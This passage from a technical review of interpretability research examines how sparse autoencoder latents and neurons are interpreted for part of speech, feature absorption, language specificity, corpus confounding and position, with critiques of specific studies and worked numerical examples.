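| Interjection | 38 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 9.0 |

High recall comes partly from how the groups were built. A group counts as active if any of its latents fires, so adding latents can only raise recall, but false positives also accumulate. If each of the 34 noun latents fired independently on 2% of words that aren't nouns, the group would be active on about half of those words.

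The same pattern was stronger on simple sentences that the researchers wrote with 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". Average recall was 0.94 and precision was 0.19. These figures imply that nearly five groups fired on each word, of which at most one was right. Latents that respond to the first token of a sentence caused some of the errors, but no single group can serve as a detector for its category.

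### How much of the result is word identity?

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity "plays a minor role" in these results. Their main evidence is a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. The probe reached an accuracy of 0.54 on random tags, against 0.88 on the real ones. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all tags equally, was 0.42 against 0.78. (Their text gives 0.97 for the real tags, but their table gives 0.78, which also fits the gap of 34 to 37 points that they report.)

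This rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, but a probe can still depend entirely on word identity without memorising each word separately. A model's vectors for "dog", "table" and "idea" may be similar because the words appear in similar contexts in the training data. A probe can then learn one rule for all of them, which is much easier than learning a random tag for each. It would be much more accurate on real tags than on random ones even if the vectors contained no information about how a word was used in a particular sentence.

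Another of their baselines tests this directly. They trained a probe on the layer 0 embeddings, which contain no context, and it matched the SAE probe, with an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.78. A probe on the raw vectors at layer 30 scored 0.92 and 0.84. Context therefore helps with part of speech, eliminating about a third of the embedding probe's errors, but the SAE probe shows no overall gain from it. This comparison makes it hard to defend the claim that word identity plays a minor role.

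The two probes could still make different errors. The SAE probe might do better on ambiguous words and worse on rare ones. Overall accuracy would not show this, because most English words have one usual tag. Suppose that 90% of the tokens in a corpus belong to words with only one possible tag, and that the rest belong to words that take one tag 70% of the time and another 30%. A classifier that always picks each word's most common tag is right on 97% of tokens, but wrong on every token where the less common tag applies. To find out whether a feature follows grammatical use, a researcher needs to report results on those tokens separately.

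Testing on unseen sentences doesn't solve this problem, because most of their words also appear in the training text. This is especially true of closed classes, where almost every determiner or conjunction will have appeared there. The 0.98 recall shows that the latents reliably fire on determiners, but they could easily be responding to individual words.

Bondielli and colleagues come close to this conclusion elsewhere in the paper, noting that a few latents for particular word forms would be enough to cover a small closed class. The share of active determiner latents was constant in templates where the determiner was always "the", and varied only when the determiner did. They therefore think the closed-class groups are small mainly because these classes contain few word forms. This seems right, and it fits the embedding result better than their claim about word identity does.

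They also found that noun latents and verb latents fire together on words like "drink", which can be either. The latents for subordinating conjunctions fire on prepositions, probably because words such as "after" and "since" can be both. A latent that responded only to grammatical function wouldn't do this. These overlaps could come from latents that respond to the word itself. Some might also reflect uncertainty about the word's function, since the words that show how "after" is being used come later.

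Results at other layers were broadly similar. There were 530 selected latents at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15, and classification accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. However, distinctiveness rose from 0.15 at layer 2 to 0.32 at layer 15, so the groups overlapped less in the middle of the model. These results come from one model and one family of SAEs. The probe weights also show only which latents help predict a tag, and these may not be the ones the model uses.

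### Why a general latent can have gaps

A latent that fires on only some words of a category may still represent something more general than a list of those words, because SAE training can also produce such gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*, and studied it using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check.

"A is for Absorption" studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on " short". Latent 1085, which responded to variants of the word "short", fired there instead. The model could still name the first letter of "short", so it still had the information.

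The "starts with S" information had moved into latent 1085. The researchers found a direction for this property by training a linear probe on the residual stream. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on " short", so it added a similar amount of the probe direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero harmed the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

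The cause is the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short", and suppose that both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The SAE has to rebuild $p + c$, and it can do so in two ways:

$$p + c \;=\; 1\cdot p + 1\cdot c \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

In the first version, a general latent and a specific latent each fire with a strength of 1, so the penalty is $2\alpha$. In the second, only the specific latent fires, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and a decoder direction that mixes $p$ and $c$. The reconstruction is equally good, but the penalty is only $1.41\alpha$. This works because "short" always starts with S, so the specific latent never adds $p$ where it doesn't belong.

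Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that one direction, present in 5% of samples, occurred only together with another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common direction stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It therefore fired on 20% of samples instead of 25%, so its precision was perfect but its recall was 0.80, even though the common direction was still present in the samples it missed.

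To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked for words on which the probe was right but none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect on the spelling than any other and its decoder direction pointed at least slightly along the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of words the probe got right that are absorption cases. It probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents contribute to the spelling together or the main latent fires weakly.

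They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. No SAE latent matched the linear probe. The researchers distinguish absorption from *feature splitting*, in which a property divides along a clear line. For example, one latent may respond to words with a lowercase "l" and another to words with a capital "L". Splitting also lowers each latent's recall, but the gaps are easy to describe, so a researcher can find the other latent and add the two together.

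Their measure only worked up to layer 17, because after that the model has already copied the letter to a later position. *SAEBench* (2025) replaced the test of the model's behaviour with a comparison of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction, which works at any layer. Absorption is still an open problem. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the SAE, uses the first-letter test for evaluation, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of related concepts.

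Every "the" is a determiner, just as every "short" starts with S, so a separate latent for "the" could absorb the determiner category. The general determiner latent might then fire on "a", "this" and "some" but not on "the". If "the" made up half of all determiners, the general latent's recall could be at most 0.5. Someone who looked only at the firings would see an arbitrary list of words and might wrongly conclude that the model has no determiner category.

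Checking decoder directions would help show whether the latent for "the" has absorbed the determiner category. If it has, its decoder direction should partly align with that of a determiner probe trained on data without "the". Including "the" might make the probe's direction reflect that word more than the category. A coverage group like those of Bondielli and colleagues may well mix latents of both kinds, and firings alone can't separate them.

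### Morphology and syntax

Some grammatical properties are easier to separate from particular words than part of speech is. Plural number, for instance, appears in thousands of words and in many languages, often with different endings. A feature that responds to plurals in both English and Turkish can't be responding only to a fixed set of English words.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. Using treebanks in those languages, they trained a probe for each combination of language and property, such as tense in German or gender in French. They then estimated how much each SAE latent influenced each probe, and compared the 32 most influential latents across languages.

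The lists overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either. At 50% overlap, two lists of 32 share about 21 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' performance on Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as much, to 64%. The overlap between different properties was much lower, averaging 13.9%, though it reached 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages express in the same ending.

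This is better evidence for grammatical abstraction than a high score in English alone. It is still indirect, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the probes on whole sentences, adding up the vectors of all the tokens in each one. Longer sentences give larger sums and are more likely to contain a plural or a past tense, so a latent that tracks length or sentence complexity could influence the probes in every language. The researchers also read examples for some of the latents and found many of them interpretable, with some firing on plural nouns or past-tense verbs across languages. This supports the grammatical interpretation, but only for the latents they chose to inspect.

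Another approach is to change one grammatical property and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, did this for 99 English and 46 Chinese phenomena, from past tense to politeness. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contained it and made a second version of each without it. They then gave each latent of an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B two scores:

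$$\text{PS} = P(\text{on with} \mid \text{off without}), \qquad \text{PN} = P(\text{off without} \mid \text{on with}).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of pairs in which adding the phenomenon turns the latent on, among pairs where the latent was off without it. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which removing the phenomenon turns the latent off, among pairs where the latent was on with it. Suppose a latent is on in 45 of the 50 original sentences and stays on in 5 of those 45 after the edit removes the phenomenon. It is off in the other 45 edited sentences. PS and PN are then both 40/45, or 0.89.

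The selected latents had an average PS of 0.79 and PN of 0.87 for English syntax, and 0.73 and 0.80 for English morphology. These scores would probably be lower on new sentences, since the researchers chose the latents by their scores on the same pairs. The threshold for "on" is also unclear. They define it as the median activation, but a latent with zero activation on most sentences has a median of zero, and their formula would then count every sentence as "on".

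A more basic limitation is that the edits change the words along with the grammar. Jing and colleagues remove a passive by replacing "is eaten" with "eats", and remove politeness by turning "Would you please sit down" into "Please sit down". A latent that responds only to the word "would" could get a perfect score for politeness if every polite sentence contained that word. The pairs control for topic, which most corpus comparisons don't, but they can't separate a category from the words that usually mark it.

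### Designs that separate form from category

*CausalGym* (2024) uses sentence pairs that can show whether a feature responds to earlier context or only to the current token. One sentence begins "The author near the senators" and the other "The authors near the senators", so the verb must be "is" in the first and "are" in the second. The word "senators" is the same in both, so any difference in a feature's activation there must come from the earlier context. The template can also take other nouns, which can show whether the feature follows the number of the subject or only the word "authors".

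*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies SAEs to a wider range of sentence pairs, taken from BLiMP. BLiMP covers 13 kinds of grammatical phenomena, and in each pair one sentence follows a rule and the other breaks it. The study sets aside 20% of the pairs for testing. The sentences in a pair still differ by a word or two, so it matters where in the sentence the activation is read.

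Homographs keep the word itself the same. In "wanted to drink" and "wanted the drink", the last token is identical but its part of speech differs. Here are invented firing rates for three latents that might all score well as noun detectors on ordinary text:

| Last word | Latent X | Latent Y | Latent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wanted the drink" (noun) | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| "wanted to drink" (verb) | 93% | 6% | 4% |
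| "wanted the very" (adverb) | 2% | 91% | 3% |

Latent X responds to the word itself. Latent Y looks like a noun latent in the first two rows, but the third shows that it responds to whatever follows "the". Only latent Z behaves as a noun latent should. The context that determines the category has to come before the word. A few closed-class homographs are also suitable. In the annotation scheme GUM follows, "to" is a particle in "wanted to eat" and a preposition in "walked to work", so a latent for either category should fire on "to" in only one of these phrases.

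The opposite test uses unseen words, keeping the category and changing the word. A researcher can divide the nouns in a treebank into two sets, choose latents using sentences with the first set, and measure recall on the second. This is stricter than holding out sentences, because no noun appears in both sets. But nouns in the second set may have embeddings similar to those in the first, so the test can't show whether a latent responds to how a word is used in context. Invented words, as in "I saw a blick", test this better if their endings don't reveal the part of speech. There are almost no new determiners or conjunctions to test, so the remaining tests for those categories are homographs and other languages.

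When examples fit both a grammatical category and a list of particular words, a judge needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge reads ten strong activations of a latent and counts it as conceptual only if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of them and no single rule about surface form explains eight or more. Surface form includes exact words, fixed phrases and local syntax, so a latent for "the", "a" and "an" would not count as conceptual, even if it responded to determiners as a category. This is a reasonable default for large surveys, where nobody can run separate tests on every latent, but the share of conceptual latents will leave out most of grammar.

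## Does a feature behave the same way across domains and languages?

To test whether a feature is specific to one domain, researchers run text from several domains through the model and compare how often the feature activates in each. Suppose a feature activates on 6% of tokens in code, 0.5% in legal text, 0.4% in medical text and 0.3% in conversation. Most people would call it a code feature. If it activated on 3% of legal tokens instead of 0.5%, it would be harder to classify, and there is no agreed cut-off for calling a feature domain-specific.

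Languages are harder to compare because their tokens differ in size. Tokenizers usually split words into more pieces in languages that are rare in their training data. If English words average 1.25 tokens and Hindi words average 4, a latent that fires exactly once per word will fire on 80% of English tokens and 25% of Hindi ones, so it will seem to favor English. Counting firings per word avoids this.

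### An entropy over languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a measure called *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE. For each neuron, they compute the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation is above zero. They then rescale these shares to add up to 1 and take the entropy:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k .$$

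With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them scores $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. One that fires on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language scores 0.75. A neuron that fires on 6% of French tokens and 0.2% of tokens in each other language gets the same score, because the rescaling removes the overall firing rate. Tang and colleagues therefore also require the neuron's frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they measured. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a Meta model from 2023, this threshold was 51.5% of tokens, which a neuron that fires only on a single French word could not reach.

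The study used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 in the 70-billion-parameter model. English had 836 of these neurons, and each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. These counts add up to about 34,500, so the average "language-specific" neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. The neurons were mostly in the early and late layers, with about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47.

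Because the method keeps a fixed percentage of neurons, it always labels some as language-specific, even in a model where none really are. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

Tang and colleagues checked their selection by setting the chosen neurons to zero. This mainly raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) in the language they had targeted. They also had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the rating for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were harder to separate. French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, but they also fell to 2.57 without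 the Spanish ones. These results are good evidence that the neurons matter for producing a language, but they don't show that each group matters for only one language.

Some of the results suggest that the neurons respond to writing systems. About 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, which Tang and colleagues think is likely due to shared characters. In one example, they removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked a question in Simplified characters. The model still wrote some Chinese, but in Traditional characters mixed with English.

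### Latents that fire mainly in one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* and called the result SAE-LAPE. They changed the selection rules because latents fire less often than neurons. In at least one language, a latent must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. It counts as specific to that language if it fires less than half as often in every other language.

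In Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, 540 of about two million latents qualified as specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while latents shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

Under these rules, a latent is "language-specific" if it is dense in one language and more than twice as frequent there as in any other. A latent that fires only on a French verb ending would fail, because it wouldn't fire on 10% of French tokens. A latent that fires on 20% of French tokens would count as French-specific even if it also fired on 9% of Spanish ones.

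As a check, Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all the latents for one language by subtracting their decoder directions, each scaled to 20% of the latent's maximum activation. Perplexity rose mostly in the targeted language, and the effect was more confined to that language than when they suppressed LAPE neurons. Adding the latents instead had little effect on the targeted language but could badly disrupt the others. Adding them could also make the model write in the targeted language, though stronger steering produced more incoherent text. Counting the latents' firings identified the language of a new text almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier. On Gemma 2, counting LAPE neurons worked about as well as counting latents.

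English was again an exception, and steering its latents had different effects. The researchers suspect that because English dominates the training data, its latents are more finely divided and not always dense. Judging from example texts, two English latents in layer 15 seem to track style, with one responding to conversation and the other to formal writing. If both passed the 98% rule, each fires somewhere in nearly every English example, so they must differ in how often or how strongly they fire in each style.

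A latent can also activate most often in one language and most strongly in another. One latent classified as Japanese-specific activated strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish-specific one also responded to verb endings in Romance languages. Someone who read only the strongest examples might have assigned these latents to the wrong language.

A latent can also distinguish two languages without representing either of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes one that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and doesn't fire on French. On a corpus of property listings, it could look like a decent detector of English.

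### Language or script?

Hindi differs from English in vocabulary, grammar and script, so a latent that fires only on Hindi could be responding to any of them. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed only the script. They took matched translations in many languages, converted the non-Latin ones into Latin letters with a standard program, and ran the LAPE selection on both versions. They compared the selected units using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

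The similarity between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE latents. It was close to zero between romanized text and English, so the model wasn't just processing romanized Hindi as English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity between shuffled and original text often exceeded 0.7.

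Verma and colleagues describe the native and romanized sets as nearly disjoint, which is a bit strong. Two sets of the same size share 46% of their units at a similarity of 0.3, and 82% at 0.7. The contrast is still convincing, because the shuffled text went through the same selection. If the low overlap came only from units that narrowly passed or failed a threshold, shuffling should have lowered the overlap too.

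Romanization also changes the tokens and produces text that was probably rare in the model's training data, especially when a program adds accents that few people type. The researchers tried to rule out that the models couldn't understand romanized text. Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B could translate it fairly well, yet the overlap remained low.

Their ablations are harder to interpret. They took neurons selected for native Hindi but not for romanized Hindi, and replaced their activations with averages from English text. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity on Hindi fell to 0.31 times its original value. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model switching to English, but that should make it worse at predicting Hindi, which would raise perplexity. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose to 7.74 times its original value. Replacing these activations clearly affects how well the models predict Hindi, but the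 results don't establish what the neurons do.

These results are compatible with the grammatical latents that Brinkmann and colleagues found in many languages. LAPE selects units that fire in only one or two languages, so it leaves out anything that many languages share. A model can have some latents for plural nouns in general and others for Devanagari text, and each method will find only one kind.

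### How mixing corpora creates a link

Confounding can affect any comparison that pools different kinds of text. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of tokens in code and 1% in prose, whatever the token. Punctuation makes up 40% of the code and 12% of the prose. With 100,000 tokens of each, the counts are:

| | Punctuation tokens | Firings on them | Other tokens | Firings on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
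| Code | 40,000 | 12,000 (30%) | 60,000 | 18,000 (30%) |
| Prose | 12,000 | 120 (1%) | 88,000 | 880 (1%) |
| Pooled | 52,000 | 12,120 (23%) | 148,000 | 18,880 (13%) |

In the pooled corpus, the feature fires on 23% of punctuation tokens and 13% of other tokens, but within each corpus the two rates are the same. The pooled rates differ because the feature fires more often on code, and 77% of the punctuation comes from code, compared with 41% of the other tokens. Domain is a *confounder*, a third variable that produces the link between punctuation and firing. More text would not remove this link, since the pooled rates would stay at 23% and 13% even with a billion tokens.

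The size of the false link depends on how much of each kind of text is in the corpus. If code made up only 10% of the corpus, the pooled figures would be 8.8% and 3.0%, and the feature would seem to fire almost three times as often on punctuation.

The simplest remedy is *stratifying*, which means making the comparison separately within each domain. Here it gives 30% against 30% in code and 1% against 1% in prose. If the researcher needs a single number, they can *reweight* the data so that punctuation and other tokens come from the same mix of domains:

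$$P_w(\text{fires} \mid \text{punctuation}) = \sum_d w_d \, P(\text{fires} \mid \text{punctuation}, d).$$

The weights $w_d$ must be the same for punctuation and for everything else. With a weight of 0.5 for each domain, the feature fires on $0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 15.5\%$ of punctuation and 15.5% of everything else. To make the two domains count equally, each punctuation mark in code gets a weight of 0.65 and each one in prose gets a weight of 2.17.

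Confounding can also make a feature look more specific to a domain than it is. A feature that fires on 50% of punctuation tokens and 2% of other tokens in every domain could fire on 21% of all tokens in code and 8% in prose, because code has more punctuation. Stratifying by token type shows that this is a punctuation feature, with the same rates in both domains.

Reweighting can hide real differences between domains. If a feature activates more on punctuation than on other tokens in code, but less in prose, the two effects may cancel, so it is better to report each domain as well as the average. Rare combinations can also make the result very noisy. If the prose contained only 12 punctuation marks, they would still receive half of the total weight for punctuation. If a combination is missing altogether, as in the toy table where all the French was encyclopedia text, no weighting can separate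 the two properties, and the researcher has to collect different text.

### The BERT illusion

A researcher who looks at only one corpus can be misled, even if that corpus seems uniform. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret single entries of the 768-number vector that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence. For each entry, which they called a neuron, they read the ten sentences with the highest activations.

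The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns alone would have supported a confident label. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

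Neurons often showed different patterns in different datasets, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators examined 25 neurons, each on one of the datasets, without knowing whether they were reading the sentences that most activated the neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets of sentences. Random directions in the vector space showed patterns in 82% of cases, so a clear pattern wasn't evidence that a neuron was special.

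Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the top sentences in any direction come from different regions depending on the dataset. A simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the edge of a dataset in some direction will often share a topic or form, even if the direction itself has no meaning. Neurons with a clear pattern did have top sentences that lay closer together, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four datasets. Third, people are good at finding patterns that aren't there. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of cases, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per case.

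They also tested whether some directions keep their meaning across datasets. They sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. I calculate from their figures that this would be about 0.5% if the datasets were unrelated, so some concepts are *global*, with a direction that means the same thing everywhere. *Dataset-level* concepts, whose direction has a meaning only within one kind of text, are much more common. They call a concept *local* if its sentences form a cluster but no direction leads to more of them.

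The neuron computes the same function on every dataset, so a given sentence always gets the same activation. The top ten sentences differ because each dataset contains different sentences to choose from. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so every top-ten sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top-ten sentence from the other. Publishing the activation values with the sentences would have shown that some of these lists consisted of fairly weak activations.

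### Do SAE latents avoid the illusion?

SAE latents should be less vulnerable, because they are zero on most text. A chess latent may never fire on a corpus of recipes, whereas every entry of BERT's vector has ten highest values on any corpus. But latents also fire weakly on some unrelated text. On a corpus with no Arabic, the strongest examples of the Arabic-script latent from *Towards Monosemanticity* would all be false positives, and they might well share some other pattern.

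A single latent can be a misleading match for a label on one dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* looked for the latent that best predicted each of many labels. The best latent for identifying news headlines published during the Obama administration had a ROC-AUC of 0.782, but it activated on strings of numbers. Headlines from those years may have contained different numbers, but there is no reason to expect the latent to indicate the Obama years in other kinds of text.

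A more general reason for caution comes from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), which derives conditions that the latents of an ideally trained SAE must meet. For instance, a latent should never fire *only* when some other latent is active. Real SAEs meet these conditions on the dataset they were trained on but increasingly fail them as the data becomes less similar to it, so the way an SAE divides activations into latents is fitted to one mix of text. This doesn't show that an individual latent changes its meaning elsewhere. However, two latents that fire independently in the training data may always fire together in another corpus, and then no statistic from that corpus can distinguish them.

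A direct test is to write a latent's explanation using one corpus and score it on others. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does this for SAEs trained on the vectors of medical search systems, and tests on five further medical corpora. This can detect an explanation that depends on one collection, though all the text is medical. For neurons, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts how many sub-collections of the Pile a neuron's strongest examples come from. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two. This count is easy to make and worth checking before naming a feature.

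### How the SAE's training text shapes its latents

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them where they improve reconstruction most. Suppose a medical term makes up one in 10,000 tokens of medical text, and medical text makes up 1% of a general corpus. In 50 million tokens, the term appears 5,000 times in a purely medical corpus and 50 times in the general one, so a latent for it improves total reconstruction a hundred times as much for an SAE trained on the medical corpus.

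In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. At similar sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. The Gemma Scope latents that the researchers list for comparison are mostly more general, such as ones for "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get".

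So if a researcher finds no latent for mononucleosis in a general SAE, that is only weak evidence that the language model doesn't represent the disease. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found latents for refusing a request in SAEs trained on chat data but not in those trained on ordinary pretraining text.

However, 183,000 of the medical examples (94%) came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format so that the SAE wouldn't need many latents for the structure of the text. This suited their purpose, but it specialised the SAE for multiple-choice questions as well as for medicine, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from each. SAEs trained on medical prose and on law exams would help separate the two effects.

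The amount of training text matters too. The medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens, and in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on general text, most latents hadn't stabilized by then. The medical latents may stabilize sooner because medical text is narrower, but some could still depend on when training stopped.

To measure how much the corpus matters, a researcher can train SAEs on two corpora and count the latents they share. If a code SAE and a law SAE shared 25% of their latents, that would be weak evidence that the domains need different features, because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% when just the random seed differed.

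### Topic, format and vocabulary

"Medical text" differs from other text in its subject, and usually also in its format, its words and its layout on the page. To tell topic from format, a researcher needs text in which they vary separately. Here are invented activation frequencies for a latent that someone has labelled "medicine":

| | Exam questions | Research abstracts | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
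| Medicine | 24% | 3% | 2% |
| Law | 22% | 2% | 1% |

The latent responds to exam questions and hardly at all to medicine. But if the researcher had compared medical exam questions with legal abstracts, the latent would have fired twelve times as often on the medical text and looked like a medical feature. More data from those two collections would not have revealed the mistake, because all the medical text is exam questions and all the legal text is abstracts.

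Comparing how often a latent fires on the same token in different domains can show whether vocabulary explains a difference in its overall frequency. For example, a latent might fire on 90% of occurrences of "patient" in both medical notes and novels, and never on anything else. If the word is fifty times as common in the notes, the latent will fire fifty times as often there, even though it isn't sensitive to the domain. A latent that does respond to medical context should fire more often in the notes even on words such as "the" and "after".

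In a similar check, Ma and colleagues took text with no reasoning in it and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each supposed reasoning latent. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the set-up.

People tend to overlook layout when they read examples. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) notes that many of the most active latents in a domain's text reflect punctuation, formatting or general patterns of discourse. A researcher can remove headings, bullet points and line breaks from legal documents, or add them to novels, and measure again how often each latent fires. If a "legal" latent starts firing on a novel once its paragraphs are numbered, its label should describe numbered paragraphs rather than law.

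## Which features track position in the text?

A token has several positions at once. One word might be the 1,500th token of the model's input and the 12th token of its sentence, and end 60 characters into its line. Position in the *context window*, the stretch of text that a model processes at one time, is a count from the start of the input. OPT models receive it directly, because they add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Positions in a sentence, paragraph or line restart at every boundary, and a model has to compute them from full stops, newlines and other cues. All of these positions coincide at the first token of a text, so a feature that fires there could be tracking any of them.

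### Neurons that fire at certain positions

While counting dead neurons in 2023, Voita and colleagues noticed some neurons that only ever fired at the first few positions, whatever the text. To find others that depend on position, they ran texts of 2,048 tokens through the OPT models. The texts came from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics (a collection of maths problems) and Codeparrot (a collection of code). They then computed the mutual information between a neuron's firing and its position in the context window:

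$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $T$ is 2,048, $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it fires across all positions. A neuron counted as positional if $I$ was above 0.05.

Suppose a neuron always fires at exactly half of the positions and never at the others. Then $f$ is 0.5, and every position contributes $\ln 2$, so the neuron scores 0.69 nats, the highest possible score for something that is either on or off. Now suppose a neuron fires only at the first four positions, in every text. Its frequency is $4/2{,}048 = 1/512$. The four positions contribute $\ln 512 \approx 6.24$ each and the other 2,044 contribute about 0.002 each, so the average is

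$$\frac{4 \times 6.24 + 2{,}044 \times 0.00196}{2{,}048} \approx 0.014 .$$

This neuron is well below the 0.05 cutoff, although position completely determines when it fires. A neuron like this would have to fire at 18 or more positions to pass. Neurons of this kind prompted the search, but the cutoff misses the ones that fire at the fewest positions.

It also admits neurons that depend only loosely on position. A neuron that fires on 34% of tokens in the first half of the window and 66% in the second half scores 0.052. Dividing the score by the neuron's own entropy, $-f\ln f - (1-f)\ln(1-f)$, gives 100% for the neuron that fires at four positions and under 8% for the loosely dependent one. Reporting both numbers makes sense because the raw score also measures how much information about position a neuron's firing could provide to the rest of the network.

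The score also depends on the number of texts, because with only a few, $f_p$ varies from position to position by chance. With $n$ texts, this adds about $1/(2n)$ nats to the score, so a neuron that ignores position would typically score about 0.05 with ten texts and 0.0005 with 1,000.

Voita and colleagues sorted the positional neurons by how their activation frequency changes along the window:

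| Type | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | switches on and off repeatedly as position increases |
| Both extremes | always fires in one range and never in another, usually on either side of a single boundary |
| One extreme | reaches "always" or "never" in some range, but not both |
| Other | varies with position without settling at either extreme |

The first three types have a strong form, in which the frequency is exactly 0 or 1 in the relevant ranges, and a weak form, in which it only comes close. The strongest oscillatory neurons behave the same way on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code, so they are probably responding to position.

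The second layer of OPT-125M, the smallest model, has ten strongly oscillatory neurons. They fire in similar patterns of position ranges, each shifted relative to the others. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. Ten on-off neurons have at most 1,024 combinations, so they can't identify every position exactly on their own, but they can narrow it down a good deal. Someone who studied only one of them would see it fire in several unconnected stretches of text for no obvious reason.

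Oscillatory neurons were the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. A 125-million-parameter model that Voita and colleagues trained themselves had strong positional neurons after 50,000 training batches, but oscillatory ones only in the version trained for 300,000. A version without position vectors still developed positional neurons, but none of them oscillated. They mostly distinguished positions before some point from positions after it.

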